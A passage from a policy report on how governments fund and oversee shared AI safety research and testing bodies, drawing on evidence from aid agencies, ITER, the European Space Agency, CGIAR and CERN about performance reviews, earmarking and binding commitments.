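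The evidence for a weak average effect is strong, because the result holds for each of the assessments, with or without the comparison group. The evidence for the two conditions is good but less secure. They are less clear in the Danish, Swedish and MOPAN ratings than in the British, Australian and Dutch ones, perhaps because the first three cover fewer bodies. The formula also implies that, for a body with no competitors and no partners, a better rating goes with about 23% less money. Lall's theory predicts no effect in that case, so a straight line probably fits the extremes badly.

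He also compared bodies that scored just above and just below a threshold in the British and Australian systems, which should separate the effect of the rating from that of real performance. But the article's text describes much smaller effects than the coefficients in its table imply, so this test adds little confidence.

Closer supervision by a funder may not raise a body's rating, either. Lall (2023), in *How effective and accountable are international development organizations?*, found that donors tended to give higher ratings to bodies with more freedom from their member states.

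### Substitutes for a shared AI testing body

Suppose several governments set up a joint body to test frontier AI, and its funders rated it highly in a review. On Lall's account, whether it got more money would depend on how many other organizations could do the same job.

A joint body that tested unreleased models would have very few competitors, perhaps one to five. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI have done most of the government testing on record. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research also test models for developers, but they are small, and they too need the companies' permission. Most of the International Network's other members have not shown that they could take over this work. With so few competitors and average partnerships, Lall's formula predicts that a rating one standard deviation higher would bring the joint body 1% or 2% more money, which is effectively nothing.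 By the same logic, a poor rating would barely reduce its funding.

Governments that fund research grants have other places to send their money. If the Alignment Project got a bad review, Canada could give its next $1 million to its own research councils, a university or one of the many charities that fund the same researchers. A good review might also attract money from those places. Performance reports should therefore matter more to a grant fund than to a testing body. The International AI Safety Report is somewhere in between, because the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations created in 2025 is a possible alternative.

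Lall counted only international institutions as competitors. For AI testing, a government's most attractive alternative may be its own institute, and Britain put its £120 million into one. Aid donors have national agencies too, so his results already reflect some of this competition. But a finance minister may prefer a national AI institute even if the joint body has excellent scores, unless the national one can't get access to the most important models.

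Charities such as Save the Children promoted UNHCR's good ratings to governments. An AI testing body's most important partners would be the companies whose models it tests. They could lobby for it effectively, but a finance ministry might question their motives. If they stopped working with the body after it got a bad review, it would lose access to their models and might have nothing left to test.

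### The UN Funding Compact

Agencies can also offer better reporting in exchange for more flexible funding. In 2019 UN member states and the UN's development agencies agreed on a Funding Compact. The agencies promised clearer reporting of results, more open accounts and closer cooperation, and donors promised less earmarking in return. Core funding was to rise from roughly a fifth of the money for UN development work to 30% by 2023. Donors would also put a larger share of their earmarked money into funds shared by several agencies.

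By their own account, the agencies did much of what they had promised. More of them published standard data on their spending, and the UN reported annual efficiency savings above its target of $310 million. Donors made progress on the joint funds, but the core share fell. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024) report in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* that agencies complain that donors broke their side of the deal even though the reforms had succeeded. They suggest that donors don't believe more flexible money would make the agencies perform better. The paper's data suggest that it would, since agencies with more earmarked money had weaker management.

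The structure of the bargain probably contributed to the failure. An agency could carry out its own reforms and prove it, but the 30% target applied to all donors together, so no single government broke its word by continuing to earmark. Each government could also hope that others would supply the flexible money. The failure also partly reflects how the target was measured. Emergencies such as Covid-19 brought in earmarked money, which lowers the core share even when no donor has cut its core payments.

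Earmarking also creates a lot of reporting. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya cite a UN inspection report that found the World Health Organization wrote 2,301 interim and 699 final reports for individual donors in 2016, or more than eight a day. If thousands of tailored reports didn't persuade donors to trust the organisation with flexible money, a few reports about AI testing may not persuade governments either. A shared AI body that offers better reporting in exchange for core funding should first get each government to commit to an amount and a date.

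### ITER and the US Congress

The ITER fusion reactor shows how a legislature can respond to a damning report. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building the reactor in southern France to show that fusion could become a source of energy. The American share of construction is about 9%, mostly in components from American companies and laboratories. Like the funders of AI safety research, ITER's members won't know for decades whether their money was well spent, but they can at least see physical progress, such as whether a magnet has arrived.

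Every two years an outside assessor examines ITER's management. In the 2013 assessment, a team led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found serious failures of leadership and decision-making. The team made 11 recommendations, including a faster change of director-general and fewer senior managers. ITER's members didn't intend to publish the assessment, but journalists had obtained a summary by the end of February 2014.

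Congress had already voted in January 2014 to bar American cash payments to ITER until the project's council adopted the recommendations, unless the energy secretary certified satisfactory progress. That summer a Senate panel proposed that the United States withdraw from the project. The Senate tried to cut American funding for it to zero in the following two years, while the House wanted to continue.

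ITER changed considerably in response. Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, became director-general in March 2015. He set up a board that brought together the central staff and the members' agencies, froze much of the design and created a reserve fund for changes. The council received a revised schedule and dated milestones for 2016 and 2017, so members could check progress every few months.

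Congress then asked the Energy Department whether the United States should stay. In May 2016 Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, recommended staying at least through fiscal year 2018, with another review before the 2019 budget. He said that management had improved substantially but that the project still had significant risks.

| Fiscal year | Funding from Congress | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $124 million | Assessment completed late in the year |
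| 2014 | $200 million | Conditions on cash payments |
| 2015 | $150 million | Senate panel had proposed withdrawal |
| 2016 | $115 million | Senate had proposed nothing |
| 2017 | $50 million | Administration had requested $125 million |
| 2018 | $122 million | Year for which Moniz had projected a need for $230 million |
| 2019 | $132 million | National Academies endorsed membership in December 2018 |
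| 2020 | $242 million | Funding stayed near this level for several years |

Performance reports may have influenced ITER's funding, though reform did not raise it immediately. The bad report gave ITER's critics in the Senate specific faults to cite and Congress a list of conditions. Moniz could defend the project in 2016 partly because the management had met many of those conditions. Funding still fell for two years after the reforms began, and it reached its lowest point just after a favourable recommendation. The improvements in management may have contributed to later increases, although these also followed an endorsement by the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

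The ITER agreement made it hard to leave. A member couldn't withdraw during the first ten years, which ended in October 2017, and one that left later would still owe its share of construction costs. These terms help to explain why the United States stayed, but not why its payments rose and fell so much, since the obligation was the same throughout. The agreement did more to keep the United States in the project than to secure its funding, because Congress still paid less than ITER needed.

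Sunk cost alone can't explain the pattern either, because funding fell and then recovered while the total already spent kept growing. The United States had put more than $1 billion into ITER by the end of fiscal 2016. Money already spent is a poor reason to spend more, but it had left half-finished components and American suppliers with contracts to protect. And as Lall would expect, nobody else was building a comparable reactor that Congress could fund instead.

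So the report probably changed ITER's management more than its funding. An AI safety body funded by voluntary contributions would have no such agreement to keep its members in while it recovered from a bad report. A government could leave at the first renewal, before a new director had time to fix anything. Better management also doesn't guarantee results. In 2016 ITER planned to first run the machine in 2025, but in 2024 it postponed the start of research operations to 2034.

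### What a report on AI safety work could measure

ITER could report that a magnet had arrived, but an AI testing body would have to report on things that are harder to count, and many of its results would be confidential. Tests are the most obvious thing to count, but the AISI exercise that went wrong in August 2026 covered seven models in 122 runs, which a report could count as one test, seven or 122. Automated testing makes the number of runs easy to increase. A body under pressure could also concentrate on open-weight models, which it can test without any company's permission, and report a high total in a year when it never examined the most dangerous systems.

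An independent reviewer with access to the confidential records could supply the missing comparison by listing every major model released that year. She could certify what share of them the body had tested before release, how many days it had for testing, and whether it could switch off the safeguards. In 2026, this list would have shown that Anthropic's decision left a gap in AISI's coverage for Mythos 5.1. The reviewer could publish the totals without revealing any test results.

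Flaws that a developer fixes before release are a better measure, because they show the testing had an effect. A minister could cite cases like the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI quickly fixed. But a target for the number of flaws would reward a tester for reporting ten trivial bugs instead of one serious weakness. A developer might even leave easy flaws for the tester to find, so that both looked good. A falling count could mean either that models are safer or that the tester has got worse. A fix may also block one version of an attack but not a slightly different one.

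A reviewer could reread a random sample of the findings, grade their severity on a scale set in advance, and check the correspondence to see whether the developer already knew about them. She could have someone repeat the original attack, and a few variations on it, against the released model. She could then certify, for example, that the developer had fixed eight of ten serious flaws before release and that seven of those fixes stopped the repeated attacks.

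She could also estimate how many flaws the testers had missed, using a method that software inspectors borrowed from biologists, who use it to count wild animals. Two teams search the same model separately. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so if it found half of all flaws, there are 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five that neither found. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true number of missed flaws is probably higher than the estimate. Using two teams also costs twice as much, which limits the method to occasional checks.

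A body that develops methods might count how many others adopt them. Downloads of its software would be easy to report but would include students and people who tried it once. A company could adopt a test because its models pass easily, and the body that wrote it would get credit for a weak test. Adoption is also slow, so a young programme would show little for several years. The reviewer could ask developers in confidence for the documents behind their release decisions, then certify how many used the method and whether any changed a safeguard or delayed a release because of it. Developers would have to agree to this, and those with the most embarrassing documents would be the least willing.

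Reproduced results are harder to fake because a second team has to get the same answer. But a body could offer only its simplest results for checking, and two teams that use the same software can make the same mistakes. For example, if a second institute had reused the setup of AISI's Zero Energy range, its test would also have had the misconfigured router that made the attack easier.

A second team can also fail to reproduce a sound result by chance. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were exactly 30%, a second team with ten attempts would still see one success or none about 15% of the time. A performance report that counted such chance failures as errors would discourage testers from offering their work for checking. The reviewer could choose results at random, have a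 cleared team from another country repeat them, and decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure.

The reviewer could tell funders whether the body tested the right models, found serious problems and got them fixed, which is much more than most funders know now. She still couldn't certify how much harm the work had prevented.

This person would be hard to find, because she would need enough technical skill to notice a bad test, and most people with that skill work for the developers, the institutes or their grantees. If the testing body chose and paid her, funders would have to trust her judgement much as they now trust the body's. Britain's National Audit Office already has a legal right to examine AISI's spending, because AISI is part of a ministry. But its report on the aid review examined DFID's process and deliberately did not assess the individual ratings. A similar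 audit of AISI would check whether it followed sound procedures, but not whether its findings were correct.

Her review would also have to be quick. In about a year, models went from failing all of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks to completing most of them. A review that took MOPAN's usual 12 to 15 months would have started before that jump and ended after it, so funders would have received a verdict on tests that were already out of date.

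## Earmarking, national return and control over the money

A government that can't judge the results of shared research can still insist on a say in how its money is spent. It can earmark its payment for a named project, give staff or computing time instead of cash, or require the shared body to spend the money in the country it came from. Any of these gives a minister something definite to show at home, but none makes the research easier to judge.

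### Principals and agents

Political scientists usually describe this with a principal-agent model. A principal, such as a ministry, hires an agent, such as a research body, because the agent has skills the principal lacks. Those skills also make the agent hard to supervise. One danger is moral hazard, in which the agent does things the principal can't observe and wouldn't approve of. A testing body might spend most of its time on easy models when its funders wanted it to examine dangerous ones. Another danger is adverse selection, in which the agent exploits information only it has. A research body's managers might know that a line of research has stalled and still recommend three more years of it.

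Denly (2021) argues in *Institutional Autonomy and Donor Strategic Interest in Multilateral Foreign Aid* that principals find it especially hard to control agents whose tasks have long time horizons. Alignment research is a good example of such a task.

Joint funding makes supervision even harder, because the governments paying into a shared budget have to agree before they can discipline the body that spends it. The United States held about 17% of the World Bank's shares in the early 2000s, more than any other country. This let it block changes to the Bank's founding rules, but it needed other members' votes on almost everything else. A funder that earmarks its money has its own contract with the body it funds and can set conditions alone.

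Such a contract controls what the agent works on but reveals little about how well the agent does it. A ministry that restricts its money to cyber tests of frontier models can check that the tests took place and claim them as its own, but it still won't know whether they were good.

### Why a government might give up control

In *Why multilateralism?*, Milner (2006) asks why rich countries would give up control over so much of their foreign aid if control is so valuable. They could spend all of it through their own agencies, but from 1960 to 1999 the median share they committed to multilateral bodies was about 32%.

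She answers that governments are agents too, with voters as their principals. Aid is unusual in that the taxpayers who fund it can't see whether it works, while the recipients, who can see, have no vote in the country that pays. Most voters want aid to go to people in need, and they suspect their government of using it to reward allies or help exporters. A government can ease that suspicion by giving money to a body it doesn't control, which leaves the government much less able to divert the money. Voters then accept a larger aid budget, and in exchange the government gives up its say over part of it.

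If this is right, governments with more sceptical voters should give more of their aid through multilateral bodies. Milner finds that pattern in data on the members of the OECD's aid committee. She also cites a 1994 survey in ten European countries about the best channel for humanitarian aid. More people chose the European Union than their own government in all ten countries, and more chose the United Nations than their own government in eight.

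Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging for shared bodies. In *The choice for multilateralism*, Milner and Tingley (2013) found weak support for multilateral aid in the United States and deep partisan divisions over it. Some people favoured sharing the burden, while others wanted to keep control. Other research has found that voters in donor countries prefer earmarked contributions because they worry about how the money is spent. A voter's preference may depend on whether she distrusts her own ministers or foreign officials more.

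With AI safety research, the link between voters and results breaks for a different reason. Voters are among the beneficiaries, but nobody can see the accidents that were prevented. Voters might also suspect a national institute of going easy on the country's own companies, or of exaggerating dangers to protect its budget. A body that no single government controlled would be less open to suspicion of favoring those companies, but probably no less open to suspicion of exaggerating dangers.

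Foreign governments might also find a testing body more believable if its core funding came from many countries. When the British and American institutes judged that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models, a sceptic in Beijing could object that both institutes answered to governments with a stake in the result. Shared core funding would help to answer that objection, but an earmarked payment from Washington for tests of Chinese models would raise it again.

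### What earmarking does to performance

Giving governments control over the money may be worth some loss of quality if it keeps them paying. In the earlier model of ten states, suppose earmarking raises the private benefit from 0.8 to 0.9 but makes the research less useful, so that each state's share of the public benefit falls from 0.3 to 0.25. A state then pays as long as it thinks the probability that the programme is good is above 0.4, rather than 0.67. It stays through one period without results and leaves after the second. But at a probability of 0.7, each unit of spending is worth 2.65 to the group, down from 2.9. Whether earmarking is worthwhile depends on how much it actually damages the research.

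The most detailed evidence comes from development lending. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) studied 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 by the World Bank, the African, Asian and Caribbean development banks, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). Over that period, earmarked money grew from almost nothing to about half of the resources of international development bodies, mostly in addition to core funding.

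The researchers counted a project as earmarked if any of its money was earmarked. They compared earmarked and core-funded projects, adjusting for country, sector and year of approval. For the World Bank, they used the 1-to-6 score that the Bank's own evaluators gave its work on each project. Earmarked projects scored 0.06 points lower on average. The researchers call this a moderate effect, typical of studies that use these scores, but it is small on a six-point scale.

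The difference in cost was much larger. In a sample of about 3,100 World Bank projects, the Bank spent around 1.5 times as much on supervising an earmarked project as on a comparable core-funded one.

One objection is that donors may earmark money for politically convenient projects that would have gone badly anyway. To address this, the researchers used the fact that donors favour some of the World Bank's 17 loan types over others. They predicted whether a project was earmarked from the share of projects of the same loan type that were earmarked that year, and still found that earmarking harmed performance. This method works only if loan type doesn't affect performance in some other way. It does, so they also adjusted for how well other projects did, but that adjustment may be incomplete.

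Heinzel and colleagues blame administrative burden. They argue that staff with earmarked money spend more time raising it, dealing with donors and writing separate reports, which leaves less time for problems in the projects themselves. The supervision costs fit this explanation, as does the finding that projects did no worse when donors co-financed them. Co-financing needs less paperwork, though costs seemed to rise there too. But the researchers didn't count reports or hours, and some of the extra supervision may be what donors wanted to pay for.

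The estimated effect of earmarking was negative for four of the five lenders but statistically significant only for the World Bank and the African Development Bank. IFAD's estimate was slightly positive, and the Caribbean bank contributed only 14 observations. More importantly, earmarking had no clear effect on whether projects achieved their objectives.

Reinsberg and Siauwijaya found a similar split in whole organisations. They took 64 assessments that MOPAN, the donors' assessment network, had made of 32 bodies, and used a statistical technique to sort the scores into two groups. Process performance covers internal procedures, such as planning, financial management and monitoring. Outcome performance covers whether results are relevant to the people they are meant for, delivered efficiently and likely to last.

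Among the 46 assessments with enough data, a body whose earmarked share was 30 percentage points higher scored about 0.40 lower on process, or more than a third of a standard deviation. The 95% range is wide, from 0.13 to 0.66. Donors might earmark more because they already think a body is badly run. The researchers tried to rule this out by using competition from similar bodies to predict earmarking. The result mostly held, but it lost statistical significance once they included all their control variables.

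They found no significant relationship between earmarking and outcomes. They nevertheless tell policymakers that earmarked money supports activities that are "less relevant and less sustainable", which goes further than their results. A sample this small could easily miss a real effect, so the question remains open.

There is decent evidence that earmarking makes a body more expensive to run and worse organised, but much weaker evidence that it makes the work less useful. The administrative burden could still be serious for a programme as small as the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute lists 15 partners in the project. If each wanted its own quarterly report, the staff would write 60 reports a year, which is also the number of projects they fund.

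Donors don't all insist on control. Sweden and Belgium have adopted policies that limit their own earmarking as far as possible.

### Geographical return at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) has made national return a formal rule. Its convention tells it to give the fullest possible preference to industry in its member states and to let them all participate equitably, "having regard to their financial contribution", according to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*. The agency measures this with a return coefficient:

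return coefficient = country's share of the value of contracts ÷ country's share of contributions

ESA weights contracts by their technological interest before adding them up, so a country can't make up for losing advanced work by winning an equal value of routine work. The ideal return coefficient is 1 for every country, and ESA also sets minimum returns for each category of programme.

Suppose the members contribute €1 billion and one country pays €100 million of it, or 10%. The agency spends €200 million on its own costs and places €800 million in contracts, all with the same weight. If that country's firms win €72 million of these contracts, their share is 9% and the coefficient is 0.9. To reach a coefficient of 1, they would need €80 million, which is still less than the €100 million their country paid.

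The rule gives ministers a figure that is easy to understand. In 2022, British organisations received 93p in contracts for every £1 that Britain invested, after overheads, according to the UK government. Its space agency set out to close the gap, and in the last quarter of 2024 it helped to secure £80 million in additional contracts. The government called this the highest quarterly return ever recorded by an ESA member. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, could present it as a success without showing that any particular satellite was worth building.

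Under ESA's national return rule, a lead contractor often has to choose its subcontractors from a specific country. Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) reported that people in the industry frequently blame this for delays. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended that ESA drop the rule altogether. The complaints are plausible, but good estimates of how much money the rule wastes are hard to find.

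ESA's member states want to keep the geo-return rule. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that the director general, Josef Aschbacher, called it "a very fundamental rule" that they strongly supported. In November 2025, with the rule still in place, they pledged €22.3 billion, the largest sum in the agency's history, according to ESA (2025). Europe's growing worries about security were probably a large part of the reason, but the pledges at least show that governments will pay generously into a shared body that has this inefficiency built into it.

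ESA has discussed a way to keep each country's payments and contracts in balance with less interference in the work. For a competition to develop new rockets, it considered letting companies choose their partners freely and then adjusting each country's contribution to match the contracts its companies won, according to European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*. This would rely on the winners' governments agreeing to pay more afterwards.

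Strict national return would do more harm in a field where a few countries have most of the best researchers. If countries A and B each paid for ten research grants, and 15 of the 20 best proposals came from A, a fund that ignored nationality would choose 15 from A and five from B. Strict return would fund the ten best from each country, so a quarter of the money would go to five projects from B that were weaker than five rejected ones from A. Under ESA's alternative, the fund would choose the best 20 and then ask A to pay for 15 of them and B for five.

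Applications to the Alignment Project came from 42 countries, but its 60 grants went to researchers in only eight, so this is a realistic worry for AI. The political reward would also be smaller than in space, because a satellite contract can support a factory, while an average grant of £450,000 pays for a few researchers.

### CGIAR's long shift to restricted money

Strong evidence of success doesn't necessarily persuade funders to give up control. CGIAR is a network of farm research centres that governments, development banks and foundations have funded together since 1971. It grew out of the research that produced the high-yielding wheat and rice of the Green Revolution. In 2020 the economists Julian Alston, Philip Pardey and Xudong Rao estimated that its benefits had been worth about ten times its costs. Even if researchers have tended to study its successes, few shared research bodies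 have a comparably strong record.

CGIAR's *Funding and finance highlights from 2017* describes the ways funders can now pay. The CGIAR Trust Fund has three channels, called windows. Window 1 supports the whole system and is the closest to core funding. Window 2 lets a funder choose a programme to support, and Window 3 lets it pay for a project it has helped to define. Bilateral funding bypasses the Trust Fund and goes directly to projects at individual centres.

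The table combines 1990s figures from Weltagrarbericht's *Changes in the Organization and Institutions of AKST and Consequences for Development* with later figures from Beintema and Echeverría's *Evolution of CGIAR Funding*.

| Period | Type of funding | Share of CGIAR's funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Restricted | 36% |
| 2001 | Restricted | 57% |
| 2011–2019, average | Windows 1 and 2 | 27% |
| 2011–2019, average | Window 3 | 23% |
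| 2011–2019, average | Bilateral | 47% |

These numbers don't form a single series. If Window 3 and bilateral money both count as restricted, the restricted share had reached about 70% in the 2010s, though some Window 3 money may have left the centres a fair amount of freedom. Window 2 money also carries a restriction, so 27% is an upper limit for core funding within the Trust Fund. In the donor records that Reinsberg and Siauwijaya used, however, CGIAR appears to have relatively little earmarked money.

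The shift wasn't steady. After CGIAR created a pooled fund, its spending grew faster from 2011 to 2015 than ever before, while bilateral money stayed at around $500 million a year, according to the *Brief history of the CGIAR Fund* (2016). Total funding peaked in 2014 at over $1 billion. Beintema and Echeverría report that by 2019, money through Windows 1 and 2 had fallen by more than half in real terms, while bilateral money had fallen by 19%.

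The most obvious alternative to the control explanation is that donors had less to give. Aid for farm research began to decline in the mid-1980s, and aid budgets are shrinking again. IFPRI's *Agrifood science in transition* (2025) reports that official aid fell by 7.1% between 2023 and 2024. Tight budgets explain why the total fell, but not why flexible money fell so much more than restricted money after 2014. Perhaps donors cut flexible money first because they could do so without ending any named project. If so, both explanations apply, since donors had to cut something and chose flexible money because they wanted visible results.

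CGIAR also expanded its work, adding livestock, water, forests and policy to staple crops. It grew from four centres to 18 by the 1990s, according to Rural 21's *Moving towards One CGIAR* (2021). A donor that cared mainly about wheat had good reason to restrict its money once the common budget also paid for policy research. This explanation fits the 1990s well, because CGIAR's work kept widening while real spending stagnated. It is less convincing after 2014, since the same 15 centres appear in the accounts for 2008, 2014 and 2019.

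The mix of funders also changed, with the Gates Foundation's share rising from nothing in the 1990s to 10% in the 2010s and the World Bank's falling from 13% to 5%. This may have contributed to the later shift toward restricted funding, but the restricted share had already risen from 36% to 57% before the foundation became a significant donor.

None of these explanations is enough alone. Earmarking grew across international development bodies in the same period, which suggests that CGIAR and the others shared a cause. That cause may well be donor governments' wish to account for their own money. High returns did little to protect CGIAR, probably because they took decades to appear and were shared by everyone, so no single donor could claim credit for a rice variety that 20 donors had paid for.

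Restricted money also went to different things. Africa south of the Sahara received more than half of CGIAR's spending in 2015, up from 41% in 1997. Beintema and Echeverría think this shift helped the region in the short term but reduced the benefits to the rest of the developing world. Projects of less than three years became common, although breeding a new crop variety can take a decade. Most of CGIAR's large programmes came to rely mainly on Window 3 and bilateral money. The exceptions were three shared services: the genebanks, which conserve seeds and plants for future breeders, and the platforms for breeding and data.

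CGIAR is still trying to win back flexible money. Its 2026 budget includes $201.7 million in expected new contributions through Windows 1 and 2 (CGIAR, 2025). In *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)*, Mendes (2025) acknowledges that pooled funding can limit donors' ability to focus on their interests. The group proposes tying council seats to contributions, with incentives for pooled and multi-year money. It also proposes that funders of restricted projects pay a fairer share of the system's running costs, for which CGIAR currently charges 2%.

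### What Canada and OpenAI bought

Canada's part in the Alignment Project looks a lot like national return. In February 2026 the research institute CIFAR committed C$1 million and announced four projects, all at Canadian universities, two in Toronto and two in Alberta (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each project gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, so the first year costs C$660,000.

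This may well be the same C$1 million that the Canadian AI Safety Institute pledged in July 2025, because CIFAR runs the institute's research programme. If so, Canada can trace its money more clearly than a funder with a 2% share in 60 projects, because it can name the researchers. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, for example, is working on how to estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI agents work together.

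Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that investing in these Canadian researchers would build "long-term economic resilience". He could make this argument before any of the projects had produced a result, and he can still use it to defend the funding if none of them does.

It is less clear how much Canada influenced the research, because CIFAR's announcement doesn't explain how the four projects were chosen. AISI might have funded them anyway, in which case Canada's money in effect paid for the next proposals on AISI's list. If AISI would otherwise have rejected them, Canada changed what the programme studies.

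OpenAI presents its contribution in almost the opposite way, promising not to influence the selection. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that independent researchers should explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans, partly because today's main methods may not work on more capable systems. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects.

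Giving up control is useful to OpenAI for the reason Milner gives. Research that OpenAI had chosen would do little to reassure anyone about its models. The company therefore needs to point to researchers it didn't pick, while a government can defend a grant by pointing to its own researchers.

The timing makes its promise fairly believable for the first round, because AISI announced the company's contribution together with the winners. A later round would be a harder test, because AISI's staff would know that a fifth of the total had come from OpenAI and might hesitate to fund a project likely to embarrass it, even if the company said nothing. OpenAI could reduce that pressure by committing money for several years, with no right to withdraw it over the choice of projects.

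| Funder | Control over the work | What it can show at home |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Runs the selection and advises applicants | Leadership of an international programme |
| Canada, through CIFAR | Money for four Canadian projects | Named researchers in Toronto and Alberta |
| Australia | None documented | Membership of the coalition |
| OpenAI | None, according to the company | Money for research it did not choose |
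| AWS | Credits that work only on its own cloud | Researchers using its computers |

Australia seems to have the weakest case at home for its contribution. It hasn't published the size of the contribution or named an Australian project that the money supports, and it can't claim, as OpenAI can, that it gave up control on purpose. In-kind support avoids some of these problems. AWS knows exactly what credits it gave and who used them, and the credits introduce researchers to its products.

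### If every funder earmarked

One earmark does little harm if the fund has enough flexible money. Suppose a fund's managers would choose to spend £10 million each on cyber testing, control methods and basic theory. If a government restricts £5 million to cyber testing, the managers can add £5 million of flexible money and still spend £10 million on each topic. An earmark changes the research only when the restricted money for a topic exceeds what the managers would have spent on it.

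If all the money came with restrictions, governments might respond to a summer of AI hacking incidents by putting £20 million into cyber testing and £8 million into control methods, leaving £2 million for theory. Each choice could be reasonable by itself. But without anyone deciding that theory mattered so little, the fund would spend twice what its managers thought sensible on cyber testing and a fifth of what they thought sensible on theory.

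Funders who must show results would probably also prefer work that produces numbers within a budget cycle. An evaluation can yield a success rate in weeks, while Bergemann and Morris's economic research may take years to affect a real product. Development agencies report that earmarked money similarly tends to go to shorter projects and to sectors where results are easier to measure.

Restricted money is also slow to redirect. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya note that during the Covid-19 pandemic, aid agencies with flexible multi-year funding could shift some of their work to health care and hygiene. An AI fund would need that freedom more often. If a government had earmarked three years of funding in early 2025 for testing models on expert-level cyber tasks, the best models would have mostly passed the test a year later, and the fund's managers would have needed the government's permission to work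 on something harder.

The easiest compromise is to let a government sponsor specific projects that the fund has already judged good enough. AISI had 101 shortlisted proposals and money for 60, so a funder could have picked several from its own country without lowering the standard much. The managers would still need flexible money for good projects that no government sponsored and for shared work that belongs to no single country, such as paying reviewers, maintaining common test software and repeating other institutes' experiments. CGIAR's equivalent was its genebanks, whose seeds might not be needed until a new crop disease arrived.

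## Binding commitments, governing councils and withdrawal

A government that wants shared research to outlast it has to make it hard for its successors to stop paying. The Alignment Project's public funders don't appear to have done this, so any of them could end its support by not making the next payment. Older international bodies have tried stronger arrangements, and four have long enough records to be useful: the physics laboratory CERN, the World Health Organization (WHO), a facility that borrows against future aid to buy vaccines, and the OECD's joint nuclear safety projects.

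### Ways to bind a successor

Annual budgets limit every such arrangement. Legislatures vote most spending one year at a time, and one parliament generally can't bind the next. American officials can't normally commit money before Congress has approved it. In *NRC Plans to Participate in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 2000-2002*, Travers (1999) told the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the agency would sign a three-year research agreement with a statement that payment depended on appropriated funds. Legally, this was little more than a plan to ask Congress for the money each year.

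Treaty dues, unlike voluntary contributions, continue until someone acts to stop them, but nobody can force a state to pay. Since the mid-1990s, Congress has usually capped American payments for United Nations peacekeeping at 25% of the total, below the assessed American share, and the difference has built up as debt. Members can also agree to hold everyone's dues down, as IAEA members did for years.

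The usual penalty for arrears is the loss of voting rights, which only matters to a government that still wants to vote. In the UN General Assembly, a state loses its vote once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. This threat led the United States to pay just enough to keep its vote in 1999. The same threat did not work at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. American law bars funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine as a member, so when UNESCO did so in 2011, the United States stopped paying its dues, which were worth 22% of the budget. It lost its vote in 2013 and left five years later.

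Notice periods give the other members time to find money and give opponents of withdrawal time to organise. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave CERN at the end of 2010. Scientists protested, and the chancellor overruled the minister within two weeks. But notice periods do not protect voluntary payments, which a government can stop on the day it announces its withdrawal.

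A multi-year pledge is weaker still. In June 2024 the Biden administration promised at least $1.58 billion over five years to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. A year later, the Trump administration's health secretary said the United States would stop contributing. A government can instead sign a contract to pay fixed instalments. If it then stops paying, it defaults, much like a borrower who fails to repay a loan.

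Pledges can also depend on what others pay. American law limits the country's contribution to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, to a third of the total, so other donors know that each $2 they give can bring in another $1. Under a matching rule like this, a cut by one large donor also reduces the matching contribution. In 2022 the United States offered up to $6 billion, but other donors pledged only about $9.7 billion, enough to release less than $5 billion of it.

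### CERN and Britain's threat to leave

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has relied on dues from its member states since 1954. Each member's share depends on its national income in recent years, so governments don't have to renegotiate every share with each budget. They sometimes make exceptions. When they approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's current main accelerator, in December 1994, they held Germany's discounted share at 22.5% until the end of 1998, according to Europhysics News (1995).

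Each member has one vote in CERN's council, whatever it pays. The 1994 deal also required financial decisions to have the support of a majority of members that together supplied at least 70% of the budget. Germany couldn't block a budget alone, but it could with one other large contributor.

CERN's member states can judge its science fairly well, because their own physicists work there and publish the results. It is harder to decide whether the science is worth the price. In March 1984 a committee under John Kendrew, a biochemist, began to review British spending on particle physics. It would consider moving some or all of the money to other sciences, according to Physics Today's *Report praises field but suggests slow-down* (1985).

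The British mission in Geneva warned that CERN would see a review of particle physics as a step towards "almost certain UK withdrawal", in a telegram listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Proposed Review of High Energy Particle Physics*. In *Review of High Energy Particle Physics (HEPP)*, the foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told the prime minister he was concerned that other countries would doubt Britain's commitment to European cooperation.

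Kendrew's committee reported in June 1985. Physics Today's *British particle physicists reject proposed cuts for CERN* (1985) reports that it wanted Britain to keep paying until CERN had completed LEP, the accelerator then under construction. According to a minister's summary in Hansard (1985), the record of Parliament, the committee advised Britain to remain in CERN beyond 1989 only at a significantly lower cost. It wanted Britain's subscription cut by 25% by 1991. Kendrew told Physics Today that 25% was the committee's best judgement of what CERN could lose without fundamental damage. He also said the real lesson was that Britain's science budget was too small.

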